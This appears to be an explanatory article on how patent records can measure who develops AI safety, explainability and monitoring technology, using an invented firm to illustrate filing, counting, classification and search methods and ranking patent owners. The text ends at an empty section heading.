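# What patent records reveal about who develops AI safety and verification technology

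## What a patent record contains

A patent is a legal title to an invention that lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling it, usually for 20 years from the filing date and only in the countries where the patent is in force. In exchange, the owner has to disclose how the invention works, and these disclosures form a public archive. The European Patent Office's central database held more than 107 million patent and related documents when the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, compiled *Counting Patent Data*. The documents follow much the same layout everywhere, with names, addresses, dates and a technical description, so economists have long counted them to find out who invents what.

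Some of these documents concern AI safety technology, meaning methods meant to make AI systems explainable, verifiable, monitored, robust, fair, private or secure. Each study of such patents draws the boundary a little differently. Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people why a model produced an output, for example by highlighting the patch of a chest X-ray that led a model to report pneumonia. AI verification means testing or proving that a system meets a stated requirement, such as that a model for insulin doses can never recommend more than a fixed maximum. AI monitoring means watching a system after its release for errors, attacks, unwanted behaviour or drift (a gradual change in the data that makes a model less reliable). A hospital might check every week, for example, whether a diagnostic model still agrees with the radiologists.

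A patent records a legal claim to an invention, but not how many people worked on it or what they spent. Analysts therefore use patents as an indirect measure of research or investment by the firms, countries and industries that develop AI safety and verification technology. The quality of that measure depends on the paperwork, and the standard guide to the paperwork is the *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

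### From first application to grant or refusal

At Quillmark, an invented company, engineers in Toronto have built a monitoring tool for a model that reads chest X-rays. The tool compares the model's recent results with those from the hospital's original trial. If the share of scans flagged for pneumonia changes too much, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, the tool withholds the model's results and sends the scans to a radiologist.

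On 10 March 2021, Quillmark files an application at the United States Patent and Trademark Office, where the OECD notes that many Canadian firms file first. Quillmark's application is the first for the invention anywhere, so its date becomes the priority date. Under the Paris Convention of 1883, Quillmark now has 12 months to file in other member countries and keep the March 2021 date. It files in Japan and China in early March 2022. If a rival published the same idea in June 2021, that paper would not count against the later filings.

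Quillmark could also have filed a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty and waited until about 30 months after the priority date to choose countries. It would still have needed national or regional applications to get patents, because no office issues a worldwide patent.

Outsiders normally cannot see a patent application until the office publishes it 18 months after the priority date, which for Quillmark means September 2022. This rule appears in European law, in the American statute reproduced in the USPTO's examiners' manual, and in Article 34 of China's patent law. Applicants can ask for earlier publication. The USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* explains that applicants in the United States can also ask the office not to publish, provided they certify that they have not filed and will not file abroad in a system with the 18-month rule. Quillmark plans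 to file abroad, so it cannot make this request. If a company interested only in the American market makes the request and the office then refuses the patent, the public archive may contain no record of the application.

An examiner then searches earlier patents and scientific literature, in any language, to judge whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and whether it has a practical use. The invention must also be of a kind that the law allows to be patented, which can be a problem for AI. Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain that patent law treats mathematical relationships and algorithms as abstract ideas. Since the American "Alice" decision of 2014, running an abstract idea on a generic computer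 has not been enough to earn a patent. Quillmark would probably fail if it claimed only a statistical test for drift, but it has a better chance if it claims a process in which the test changes what happens to a patient's scan.

Examination is mostly negotiation. The American examiner finds a conference paper on drift in hospital data and objects that it makes Quillmark's main claim obvious. Quillmark narrows the claim, and the office grants the patent in April 2024. The Japanese examiner reads the same paper and refuses the application. In China, an applicant has three years to request examination. Quillmark is short of money and never requests it, so the application lapses.

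A three-year wait between filing and grant is normal. The OECD gave a range of two to eight years, while Thomas and Murdick put the American average at just under two years in 2020. Some patents take much longer than average. The consulting firm Accenture applied for *Explainable artificial intelligence* by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) in June 2018 and received the patent in March 2023.

### One invention, several totals

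Quillmark has one invention. An analyst can truthfully report it in at least four ways.

| Unit | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Patent families | 1 | Everything that descends from the filing of March 2021 |
| Applications | 3 | United States, Japan, China |
| Grants | 1 | United States |
| Published documents | 4 | Three published applications and the American grant |

A patent family is the group of documents, often from several countries, that cover one invention. Database searches commonly return individual publications, so counting the results can count the same invention several times. Analysts tell the documents apart by the kind codes at the end of each document number. As a rough rule, A marks a published application and B a grant. An American application might end in A1, for example, and the patent granted from it in B2. WIPO warns that the rule doesn't hold for all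 periods and countries. Before 2001, for example, the American office published only granted patents and marked them A.

The choice of unit changes large totals too. Thomas and Murdick assembled a database of patents on AI of every kind, not just safety, from January 2000 to March 2020. It holds 287,532 documents in 155,770 families, so counting documents gives a total about 85% higher than counting inventions. Fewer than one in five documents are grants. A family can be far larger than Quillmark's. One American patent in WIPO's practice data on drones belongs to a family of 28 publications.

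The European Patent Office defines "family" in two ways, which it explains in a guide (EPO, 2017). A simple family contains documents that cover identical technical content and share all their relevant priority filings. An extended family is looser. Each member needs to share only one priority filing with one other member, so some members may be linked only through a chain of others. The guide gives the example of four American applications, the first for a lacing design and each later one adding a new feature. They form four simple families and one extended family.

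Suppose Quillmark improves its tool in 2023 so that it also diagnoses the cause of the drift. If it files the improvement in the United States as a "continuation in part", an application that repeats the old material and adds some new, it starts a second simple family inside the same extended one. An OECD working paper, *Insight into different types of patent families*, found that the common definitions give identical results for about 75% of families with priority dates in the 1990s, because most families have a simple structure. The results differ for inventions that their owners keep extending.

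### What each field records

Here is the front page of Quillmark's American patent, slightly simplified. The company holds its patents through a subsidiary in Dublin.

| Field | Entry | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Monitoring of a diagnostic model | Subject of the invention |
| Inventors | Two engineers, Toronto | Where the work took place |
| Assignee | Quillmark Patents Ltd, Dublin | Who owns the rights |
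| Office | United States | Where the owner sought protection |
| Priority date | 10 March 2021 | Approximate date of the invention |
| CPC codes | G06N 20/00, G16H 50/20 | Technical field |
| Patent citations | Nine earlier patents | Earlier technology |
| Other citations | Four research papers | Links to published science |

The Accenture patent counts as Canadian by inventor, Irish by assignee address, because the assignee is a Dublin company, and American by office of first filing. The OECD recommends using the inventor's country to measure inventive activity and the applicant's country to measure ownership, and it cautions that some multinationals keep affiliates abroad just to file patents. Assignee names can also become outdated, because most offices do not require new owners to register and a patent can change hands without any change in the database.

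Patent counts also depend on the choice of date. The OECD prefers the priority date because it is closest to the invention, whereas the grant date depends on how busy the patent office was. In the OECD's figures for the European Patent Office in 2000, OECD countries had 27,139 patents by grant date, with the United States well ahead of Germany, but 31,210 by priority date, with Germany in the lead.

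CPC codes come from the Cooperative Patent Classification, which patent offices use to sort patents by technical subject. The codes get more specific from left to right. In G06N 5/045, G stands for physics, G06 for computing, and G06N for computing based on specific computational models. The number 5 narrows this to knowledge-based models, and 5/045 to explanation of inference, including explainable AI. The older International Patent Classification (IPC) added a code with the same number and title only in January 2023, according to Patent Classification Explorer's *G06N 5/045*. Accenture's patent carries that IPC code even though the firm applied in 2018, so a code can be newer than the invention it labels. Quillmark's two codes stand for machine learning and computer-aided diagnosis. Neither refers to monitoring, which helps show why looking up a code isn't enough to find safety patents.

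Citations list the earlier work that the examiner compared with the invention. They can connect a patent to academic research, though citation practices differ between patent offices. American applicants have to submit the references they know of. At the European Patent Office this is optional, and the examiner compiles the list and tries to keep it short. A long list of citations in an American patent may therefore reflect procedure more than a close connection to research.

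### Claims and description

The document's legal force comes from its claims, which are numbered statements of what the owner may stop others from doing. Quillmark's first claim originally covered any method that compares a diagnostic model's recent results with its earlier ones and raises an alert when they diverge. After the negotiation, it covers only methods that also withhold the results until a radiologist has looked at the scan, so a competitor whose tool just sends an alert no longer infringes.

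The description is much longer and freer. Quillmark's mentions that the method would also suit loan decisions, that an alert could come with a heat map explaining the model's output, and that hospitals could use the tool to compare error rates between groups of patients. The patent protects none of this unless a claim covers it. Applicants include the extra material partly because the law requires them to disclose enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention, and partly so that they can claim more later. An applicant can file a "continuation" with new claims, but only on subject matter that the parent application already disclosed.

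The number of safety patents counted depends a good deal on which part of the text is searched. Someone who searches the full text for "explaining" will find Quillmark's patent and may classify it as XAI, but someone who searches only the claims won't find it. The count also depends on which version is searched. The EPO's *European Patent Guide* explains that a European application is published with its claims as filed, so it shows the protection the applicant sought. The granted patent contains the claims as they stood after examination.

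### From legal claim to research measure

There is decent evidence that patent counts reflect companies' technological performance. The OECD cites a study by Hagedoorn and Cloodt of 1,200 companies in high-technology industries, which concluded that the counts reflect it very well. That finding is about many companies taken together. A single patent supports much weaker conclusions, because most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. In a 2005 survey that the OECD also reports, owners made no industrial or commercial use of about 40% of the patents, and they held nearly half of those unused patents to block competitors. Patent counts also leave out inventions that companies keep secret.

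Analysts also have to decide whether to include failed applications. The ETO's *Map of Patents*, a public tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown, includes them because an application shows what an organisation was trying to develop even if it is refused, and does so years before any grant. As a result, the data contain some work that examiners did not consider new. Quillmark's case supports including failed applications if the aim is to measure research. The engineers in Toronto did the same work whatever the American, Japanese and Chinese patent offices decided, and a family dated by its priority filing records that work once. Grants are more useful for finding out who can exclude whom from a market.

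Investment is harder to infer from a patent record. Foreign filings cost money, and ETO treats them as a sign that the owner thinks an invention is worth protecting in several markets. By that standard, Quillmark looked confident in its tool in March 2022. Two years later, it had let the Chinese application lapse for lack of money, though the tool was as good as before.

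## How analysts decide which patents concern AI safety

Patent offices have no classification code for AI safety as a whole, and nothing on the front page of Quillmark's patent marks it as a safety patent. To count such patents, analysts have to write a definition and then find the documents that meet it.

The number of patents analysts count can depend heavily on how they define AI safety. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) repeats figures for April 2022 from the China Academy of Communications Research, in which privacy protection accounts for 63% of patents, interpretability for 10% and fairness for 6%. The paper gives these as shares of all AI patents worldwide, which is hard to believe because it would leave little room for image recognition, speech or robots. They are more likely shares of the patents on trustworthy AI. If so, an analyst who leaves privacy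 out of the definition excludes almost two-thirds of those patents.

### Making AI safe and using AI for safety

Many of the hard cases are inventions that use AI to make something else safer. A rough test is whether the problem the invention solves would exist without AI.

A car's collision sensor that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians and apply the brakes falls outside AI safety technology, because cars hit pedestrians long before neural networks existed. A patent would count if it claimed a check that detects when fog has made the network unreliable and switches braking control to the radar, because that invention addresses a failure of the AI. Someone studying road safety might reasonably want to include both patents, but that count would need a name other than "AI safety".

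An AI tool that monitors factory machines fails the test for the same reason. It uses sound to predict when a bearing will break, so it monitors the bearing rather than an AI system. JD Supra's *The Recent Expansion of Patent Eligibility for AI Inventions Before the USPTO* describes a contrasting American case from November 2025, *Ex parte Mittal*. The application claimed a way to detect data drift in a deployed model and correct it by retraining the model, which is AI monitoring in the full sense. The appeal board overturned the examiner's view that the law did not allow a patent on it. Applications for both inventions could use "monitoring", "anomaly" and "machine" on every page, so a search for those words may not separate them.

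Privacy methods are harder to sort. Encrypting a hospital's records protects patients whether or not anyone trains a model on them, so it is ordinary data security. Preventing a trained model from revealing the records it learned from is a safety method. Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans, may or may not count as one, depending on its purpose. The hospitals may want to protect patients, or the files may just be too large to move. The classification code for federated learning, G06N 3/098, also covers techniques for spreading training over many computers, so the analyst has to read the patent to find out what the invention is for.

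A patent on a medical model may mention explainability only in its description, as Quillmark's does with the heat map. An analyst who counts only what the claims cover would leave it out. This rule can also miss relevant patents if the analyst searches the claims for obvious words. A claim might describe "a contribution score for each input", which a specialist would recognise as XAI, without using the word "explain".

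### Searching by classification code

In the simplest search, the analyst picks CPC codes, retrieves every patent that carries one of them, and groups the results into families. Examiners assign the codes, so the search doesn't depend on the applicant's language or choice of words.

Explainability has a dedicated code, G06N 5/045. The USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) reserves it for inference or reasoning models that explain their conclusions to a user "in the context of diagnostic or decision support". The definition also lists words that patents often use for this subject, including "anomaly", "fault", "abnormal" and "alarm" as well as "explanation". Such words suit expert systems, an older kind of AI that reasoned from stored rules and could show an engineer which rules pointed to a broken pump. They also make it easy for patents on plain fault diagnosis to end up under the code.

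Trea's *Explanation of inference steps*, a commercial listing of American patents under G06N 5/045, shows this mixture. Its 30 grants from January to July 2025 include an Accenture patent on counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision, as well as an apparatus for diagnosing semiconductor equipment, a system for predicting patients' health and a "sports strategy predictor". The applications include one from the chipmaker Micron on moving data to and from borrowed memory. Any of these documents may claim some form of explanation, but titles can mislead, so analysts would need to read them before counting them as XAI.

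The code also misses relevant patents. Under the USPTO definitions, a patent on a rule-based model that works inside a neural network belongs only under G06N 3/042, even if the rules are there to explain the network. If a second neural network explains the first, the patent belongs under G06N 3/045, which covers combinations of networks. A patent that uses a neural network without describing it is classified by its field of application and may have no G06N code, so a hospital's safety tool could be listed among thousands of medical patents.

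Other branches of AI safety have worse classification codes or none. WIPO's *G06N Computing Arrangements Based on Specific Computational Models* (2025), the official international list for this part of the classification, has no group whose title includes "verification" or "monitoring". The nearest codes are listed below.

| Subject | Nearest code | Why it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by proof | G06N 5/013, automatic theorem proving | Covers computer proofs about anything, not just about AI |
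| Verification by testing | G06V 10/776, validation and performance evaluation | Covers only image and video recognition |
| Monitoring | G06F 11/00, error detection, error correction and monitoring | Covers computing of every kind |
| Adversarial robustness | G06N 3/094, adversarial learning | Includes attacks as well as defences |

The theorem-proving code exists in the CPC but not in the international list. The testing code dates from January 2022, according to Patent Classification Explorer's *Validation; Performance evaluation*. An office might use it for a method of testing a chest X-ray model, but not for a method of testing a model that approves loans. One of the many subgroups of G06F 11/00, shown in Trea's *Performance evaluation by modeling*, covers how well a computer system performs, whether or not the system runs AI.

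Adversarial robustness comes closest to having its own code. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car read it as a speed limit sign. G06N 3/094 covers making such examples, detecting them and training models to resist them, along with attacks that poison the training data or steal the model. The word "adversarial" also describes generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data, usually with no attack involved. These networks have their own code, G06N 3/0475, but *G06N3/094*, a listing of patents under the robustness code, includes one that uses such a network to simulate data and another on reducing the bow in semiconductor wafers.

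### Searching by keyword

Keyword searches can find patents that no classification code identifies. The analyst lists terms and synonyms, decides which parts of the document to search, reads a batch of results and revises the list. A search for "drift" together with "machine learning" would probably find Quillmark's patent, while "drift" alone would also return patents about ocean currents and ageing voltmeters.

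Most careful searches combine keywords with patent classification codes. The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2024) gives a good example, though it covers AI in general rather than safety. The office built three sets of Japanese applications filed from 1988 to 2022. One held 25,937 applications with a G06N code, another 29,305 with codes for areas where AI is common, and the third 57,845 with AI keywords in the abstract or in the passages that state the problem and its solution. After removing duplicates, the office had 82,351 applications.

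The two code-based sets hold at most 55,242 different applications, so at least 27,109 of the 82,351 in the collection, about a third, were found through keywords alone. Another 24,506 had a relevant code but none of the keywords. An analyst who relied on either method alone would have missed a large part of the collection. The office worked from the database records and did not read the documents, so its figures don't establish how many of the applications really concern AI.

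The Japan Patent Office based its codes and keywords on an earlier WIPO study. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* publishes the key phrases and codes for each category of AI, so others can rerun the searches. Commercial reports are often less open. PatSnap's *Explainable AI Patent Landscape 2026* counts 5,644 patent families in explainable AI and ranks their owners, but it doesn't include the search query. The most cited patents in its results include one on "vibration digital twins", which are computer copies of vibrating machinery, and one on managing fleets of robots. PatSnap warns that the results may include broad or adjacent patents.

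The best evidence on what safety words mean in practice comes from research papers. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, most of them from the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. It had to drop "valid" and "accurate" because almost any AI paper might use them. The remaining words still appeared in 322,209 papers, or 14%.

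They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all, and compared the use of the word with NIST's definition. The results varied a lot from word to word:

- **Safety:** About half the papers used AI to make something else safer, such as a building site or a factory. Around a third of the 50 concerned autonomous vehicles.
- **Security:** Again about half applied AI to a security problem, usually in computer networks. Another eight mentioned security only in passing, including one that gave food security as a reason to monitor crops.
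- **Reliability:** More than half matched NIST's meaning. About a third wanted to make something other than AI reliable, for instance a tunnel-boring machine.
- **Bias:** Nearly two-thirds used the word in a technical sense, as in the "weights and biases" inside a neural network, although the summary of the same study calls the split even.
- **Explainable:** Most papers meant XAI.

So "explainable" is a fairly good search term but "safety" is a poor one, which makes AI safety patents harder to count. These proportions come from highly cited papers and may not carry over to patents. The terms could well be less reliable in patents, which contain a lot of legal boilerplate and generic technical language. Drafters also have no reason to avoid calling an invention robust, secure and reliable.

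### Grouping patents into clusters

Codes and keywords judge each patent on its own. Clustering uses the connections between patents, and the main public example is Georgetown's Map of Patents, which divides the world's patents into about 116,000 clusters. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset describes how this works:

1. ETO gathers patents into families and treats each family as one document. It leaves out design and plant patents and any family without a title or abstract.
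2. It links families that cite each other, families with similar titles and abstracts, and families whose classification codes have similar descriptions. To compare texts, a language model turns each one into a list of numbers, which come out close together for texts on similar subjects.
3. A program called the Leiden algorithm tries many ways of dividing this network into groups. It keeps the division with the highest "modularity", meaning many links within groups and few between them.
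4. The algorithm involves some chance, so ETO runs it five times. It keeps a link only if the two families land in the same cluster in at least two runs, and then clusters the families again using the remaining links.
5. It dissolves clusters of fewer than 50 documents and moves each document to the remaining cluster with which it has the strongest connection.

ETO last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025, and between rebuilds it adds new patents to the existing clusters. A language model writes each cluster's title and summary. A second step checks them, but ETO warns that they may still contain invented details, so an analyst who picks out safety clusters by title alone could be misled.

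None of these steps uses a subject label such as "AI". Labels for emerging technologies are based on the codes on each patent family, with keywords added where the codes are not enough. ETO takes its AI subfields from the categories of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and mentions no subfield for safety. Filtering the map by subject shows the clusters in which at least 10% of the patents have that label.

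That threshold has a large effect even for AI as a whole. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that produced the clusters, 30,841 clusters (26.5% of the total) contain at least one AI patent. In one of CSET's examples, the 10% filter hides a cluster of 1,138 patents on compressing and searching genome sequences. Between 5% and 10% of those patents concern AI, so at least 56 AI patents are hidden. Another example is a cluster of 3,424 patents on detecting when people fall, which the filter shows because between 10% and 25% of them concern AI, although at least 2,500 do not.

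Safety patents would be affected more, because many of them resemble other patents in their field of application. Quillmark's tool shares its codes, its vocabulary and probably its citations with other patents on medical images. CSET describes a cluster of 2,717 patents on processing lung images. If Quillmark's patent were in that cluster with 99 others on checking or explaining models, the 100 patents would make up less than 4% of it. A 10% threshold for safety would exclude all of them, while a 3% threshold would include them along with more than 2,600 patents on other things. The map lets users adjust the threshold for its main technology fields, but no setting avoids this trade-off.

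Clusters are therefore better for exploring patents than for counting them. An analyst can start with a few known safety patents, look through their neighbours for terms no one had thought of, such as "contribution score", and add those terms to a keyword search.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from examples which patents concern AI safety. People read hundreds or thousands of patents and label each one as relevant or not. The analyst trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the errors are tolerable, the analyst then uses it to sort the whole collection.

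Two measures describe the errors, and they apply equally to a search by code or keyword:

Precision = true matches ÷ (true matches + false matches)

Recall = true matches ÷ (true matches + missed patents)

Precision is the share of retrieved patents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant patents that the search retrieves. High precision or high recall is easy to achieve alone. An analyst who labels every AI patent a safety patent gets 100% recall, but the resulting list is useless because it doesn't separate safety patents from other AI patents.

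The most accurate recent classifier for AI patents comes from Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. They adapted PatentSBERTa, a language model trained on patent texts, using patents that USPTO researchers had labelled by hand. For training, they used four-fifths of the labelled patents, and they tested the classifier on the rest. Of the 2,465 test patents, 492 were relevant. The classifier found 449 of these and wrongly accepted 14 others, which gives 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall.

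The model behind the USPTO's own AI dataset reportedly had only 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall, even though it classified about 87% of patents correctly. The overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most of the patents had nothing to do with AI. If four in five patents are irrelevant, a model that rejects every patent is right 80% of the time.

Fang and colleagues built their classifier to recognise AI in eight subfields, including machine learning, speech, vision and hardware. Safety isn't one of them, so the 97% figure doesn't support a count of safety patents. A method for explaining why a bank refused a loan and a method for choosing which shoe advert to show are both correct matches, and even a perfect version of the classifier wouldn't distinguish between them.

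Nor can analysts assume that a new safety classifier built in the same way would be as accurate. It would need its own labelled examples, with enough positives and with plenty of collision sensors and factory monitors among the negatives, and the labellers would have to agree on those cases. Evolutionary computation, a family of methods that improve solutions by mutation and selection, had the weakest results of the eight subfields. The classifier had only 26 positive examples to learn from and found none of the six in the test. It was still right 81% of the time because it rejected nearly everything.

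Precision also depends on how common relevant patents are. They made up about a fifth of the test cases, and the classifier wrongly accepted about 0.7% of the irrelevant patents. If only 2% of the patents had been relevant, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 73%, because there would have been far fewer relevant patents to find and more irrelevant ones to accept by mistake.

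The test figures also apply only to American patents. Fang and colleagues go on to compare these with Chinese patents, for which they had no hand-labelled test set. Instead, they checked that the Chinese patents the model picked tended to cite American AI patents and share their vocabulary. This is decent evidence that the classifier works on Chinese patents, but it doesn't measure precision or recall.

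An AI classifier can do the first stage of a safety search by removing patents that don't concern AI, but each stage will miss some relevant patents. If the first stage keeps 91.3% of the relevant patents and the safety search finds 90% of those, overall recall is about 82%. Recall could be lower if the classifier misses safety patents more often than other AI patents, for instance because they read like patents on medical devices or software testing.

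### Correcting the total

A raw count of search results can mislead. Suppose that 2,000 patents in a collection of 100,000 AI patents concern safety. A search that finds 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly returns 2% of the other patents (its false-positive rate) would return 3,760 patents, of which only 1,800 concern safety.

| | Safety patents | Other AI patents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns | 1,800 | 1,960 | 3,760 |
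| Search leaves out | 200 | 96,040 | 96,240 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the search's 3,760 results are safety patents, a precision of about 48%, even though the search classifies about 98% of all patents correctly. Reporting 3,760 as the number of safety patents would overstate it by 88%.

In practice, the analyst sees only the 3,760 results and can estimate how many are true matches by reading a random sample. Ideally, two people judge each patent separately and then discuss their disagreements. In a sample of 400, about 191 would concern safety, so the estimated number of true matches is 3,760 × 191 ÷ 400, or about 1,795. A sample of this size leaves a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points in the precision, so the true matches probably number between 1,600 and 2,000.

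This still leaves out the patents that the search missed, whose number is harder to estimate. Reading a random sample of the 96,240 remaining patents would give an estimate too imprecise to be useful, since only about one in 480 concerns safety. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two safety patents, and finding two would be consistent with anything from around 20 to 700 missed patents in total.

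A better way is to assemble a list of known safety patents by some other route, perhaps from the products of companies that sell monitoring tools or from the patents that cite a well-known XAI paper. If the search finds 90 out of 100, its recall is about 90%. The full correction is:

Estimated total = patents returned × precision ÷ recall

Here that gives 3,760 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.9, or about 1,995, close to the true 2,000. However, the analyst has to compile the list independently of the search. If the analyst found the hundred patents by searching for "explainable", a search that includes "explainable" will appear to have excellent recall even if it misses every patent that uses other words.

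Correcting the total for false matches doesn't correct the ranking of patent owners, because some owners have more false matches than others. A maker of factory equipment will have far more than a start-up that sells only explanation software. Suppose a search returns 150 patents for the equipment maker, of which 30% concern AI safety, and 100 for the start-up, of which 80% do. The equipment maker ranks higher by raw count, but it has 45 safety patents and the start-up has 80. To compare the two, the analyst has to read a separate sample of each owner's results.

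## Companies, universities and other owners

No patent office appears to have ranked the owners of AI safety patents. Most published rankings cover all of AI, and the narrower studies are small. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) found only 28 patents on its subject and sorted them by theme. In a sample that small, an owner with three or four patents could rank first.

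The most detailed figures come from PatSnap, whose search for explainable AI (XAI) returned 5,644 patent families. The search covered only XAI, so it leaves out most patents on verification, monitoring and other branches of AI safety. The results may include adjacent patents, so each owner's total counts search results rather than confirmed XAI inventions. PatSnap features a patent published on 25 June 2026, so the data are from that day or later.

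### Who owns the explainable AI patents

PatSnap ranks owners one by one. The table sorts its top 20 names by type.

| Type of owner | Names in the top 20 | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | SR University 151, Vellore Institute of Technology 140, CVR College of Engineering 43, SR University Warangal 42, five others 179 | 555 |
| Large technology firms | IBM 95, Fujitsu 84, Microsoft 35, Intel 33 | 247 |
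| Portfolio companies | Strong Force VCN 93, Strong Force TX 46 | 139 |
| Industrial firms | Ericsson 44, Siemens 37, Bosch 32 | 113 |
| Specialist start-ups | UMNAI 87 | 87 |
| Individuals | Nozomu Kubota 33 | 33 |

Some families name several applicants and count once for each, so the totals may overlap a little.

The five largest owners hold 566 of the 5,644 patent families, or 10%. PatSnap calls the field moderately concentrated because these five hold 24% of the families that belong to the largest hundred owners, which makes the field sound more concentrated than it is. The 24% figure implies that the largest hundred hold about 2,360 families, so more than half of all families belong to smaller owners, each with at most 28.

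All nine universities and colleges in the table are Indian. PatSnap attributes SR University's total to research output rather than a plan to enforce patents. Whether companies build on university patents seems to vary by country. In a study that didn't cover India, Fang and colleagues found that most citations to American universities' AI patents come from other academic institutions, while private firms in China cite patents from universities and state bodies more often than they cite each other's.

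IBM's large research programme covers more than explainable AI (XAI). IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* also lists AI testing, adversarial robustness and privacy among its topics, so IBM probably owns safety patents that a search for XAI would not return.

A company's total AI patent filings are a poor guide to its XAI filings, because the biggest AI filers are mostly missing from the XAI list. According to IFI Claims' *Inventing AI*, Samsung filed the most AI applications worldwide in 2025, with 2,162, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. None of the three is in PatSnap's top 20, so none has more than 28 XAI families under any one name.

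Part of the contrast may come from what each study counts. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, found that multinationals are a minority of applicants but account for most of the granted patents. Fang and colleagues, who also counted only grants, found IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon dominant in the United States. PatSnap's ranking doesn't separate grants from applications, so an unexamined application counts as much as a patent in force. A ranking by grants could put the companies higher.

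UMNAI, a small company that specialises in explainable AI, has more patent families in the search than Fujitsu. Trea's listing for the explainability code includes a patent granted to UMNAI in July 2025, with Angelo Dalli as the inventor.

PatSnap calls the two Strong Force companies "patent assertion vehicles", meaning that they make money by licensing patents or suing over them, not by selling products. Their totals are probably the least reliable in the table. Strong Force VCN's most common code in the search is for business administration, with 77 records. VCN apparently stands for "value chain network", a phrase in the title of the robot fleet patent among PatSnap's most cited results. An analyst who read all 93 families might count rather few of them as XAI.

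### Split names and related companies

The same owner can appear in a patent database under several names, because people type its name differently or because it files through subsidiaries, as Quillmark does in Dublin. Microsoft appears in PatSnap's ranking as Microsoft Technology Licensing LLC, the subsidiary that holds its patents.

SR University is in Warangal, so "SR University" and "SR University Warangal" are almost certainly one institution. The two Strong Force companies are separate legal entities, but PatSnap refers to a "Strong Force family" in another report on AI computing. Merging the names changes the top of the ranking.

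| Owner | PatSnap's total and rank | Total and rank after merging |
|---|---|---|
| SR University | 151 (1st) and 42 (10th) | Up to 193 (1st) |
| Vellore Institute of Technology | 140 (2nd) | 140 (2nd) |
| Strong Force | 93 (4th) and 46 (7th) | Up to 139 (3rd) |
| IBM | 95 (3rd) | At least 95 (4th) |
| UMNAI | 87 (5th) | 87 (5th) |
| Fujitsu | 84 (6th) | 84 (6th) |

The merged totals are upper limits because some families may name both applicants and so be counted twice. Strong Force would still overtake IBM unless nearly all of the TX company's families also name the VCN company.

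IBM's total is a lower limit. PatSnap gives 95 families for IBM's "primary listing" and notes that the company operates through several entities, but doesn't combine their totals. It lists two families that IBM filed jointly with its Chinese subsidiary and two with its German one, but these four already name the parent, so they don't add to the 95. IBM would need another 46 families held by subsidiaries alone to overtake Vellore.

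CSET merges variants of a company's name by hand in PARAT, its tracker of companies' AI activity, such as "Intel", "Intel Corp" and "Intel Corporation" (*Examining Patent Data in PARAT*, 2022). IBM ranks first in PARAT for AI patents of every kind filed from 2010 to 2019, followed by Microsoft, Google, the Chinese insurer Ping An and Baidu. In CSET's wider dataset of all patent filers, the top five for the same years are IBM, Baidu, Tencent, Samsung and the State Grid Corporation of China.

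CSET attributes the difference to PARAT covering only a limited number of selected companies, but this can't fully explain it. Microsoft ranks above Baidu in PARAT and below it in the wider dataset, and adding companies to a ranking doesn't change the order of those already in it. Merging names probably accounts for some of the difference, since a company whose patents are spread over many subsidiaries ranks lower when each subsidiary is counted as a separate owner.

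Whether to count related companies as one owner depends on the question. An analyst asking who could sue over XAI patents should combine the two Strong Force companies if the same people control both. To learn which IBM laboratory did the work, the analyst should keep the subsidiaries separate and also check the inventors' addresses. Even careful analysts sometimes have to guess. In one patent study, WIPO named "the most probable entity" as the owner.

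### The effect of the latest filings

The universities' lead depends almost entirely on filings from 2025 and 2026. PatSnap credits SR University with 151 families, only one of them from the "recent" three years, yet describes it as a new entrant that built its whole portfolio recently. The "recent" period apparently ends in 2024, because the 69% growth PatSnap reports matches the rise in its annual totals from 1,047 families in 2019–2021 to 1,768 in 2022–2024. SR University's other 150 families would therefore have come later.

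PatSnap also gives each leading owner's percentage change between the two periods, from which one can estimate the earlier count.

| Owner | 2019–2024 | Other years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR University | 1 | 150 | 151 |
| Vellore Institute of Technology | 1 | 139 | 140 |
| IBM | 86 | 9 | 95 |
| Strong Force VCN | 91 | 2 | 93 |
| UMNAI | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| Fujitsu | 79 | 5 | 84 |
| Strong Force TX | 42 | 4 | 46 |
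| Ericsson | 42 | 2 | 44 |

The Strong Force companies, UMNAI, IBM and Fujitsu would top a ranking that stopped at the end of 2024, and the two universities would barely appear in it.

The ranking puts the companies at a disadvantage in the later years. Under the 18-month rule, most inventions from 2025 were still secret in the summer of 2026 unless the applicant had asked for early publication. The two universities presumably did ask, since PatSnap counted so many of their families. So to some extent the ranking compares the universities' newest applications with the companies' older ones.

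The delay can't explain the whole gap, though. IBM had 27 families in 2022–2024, or nine a year. At that rate, it would need more than six years to add the 56 families that separate it from SR University. The universities have in fact filed many applications in a short time.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

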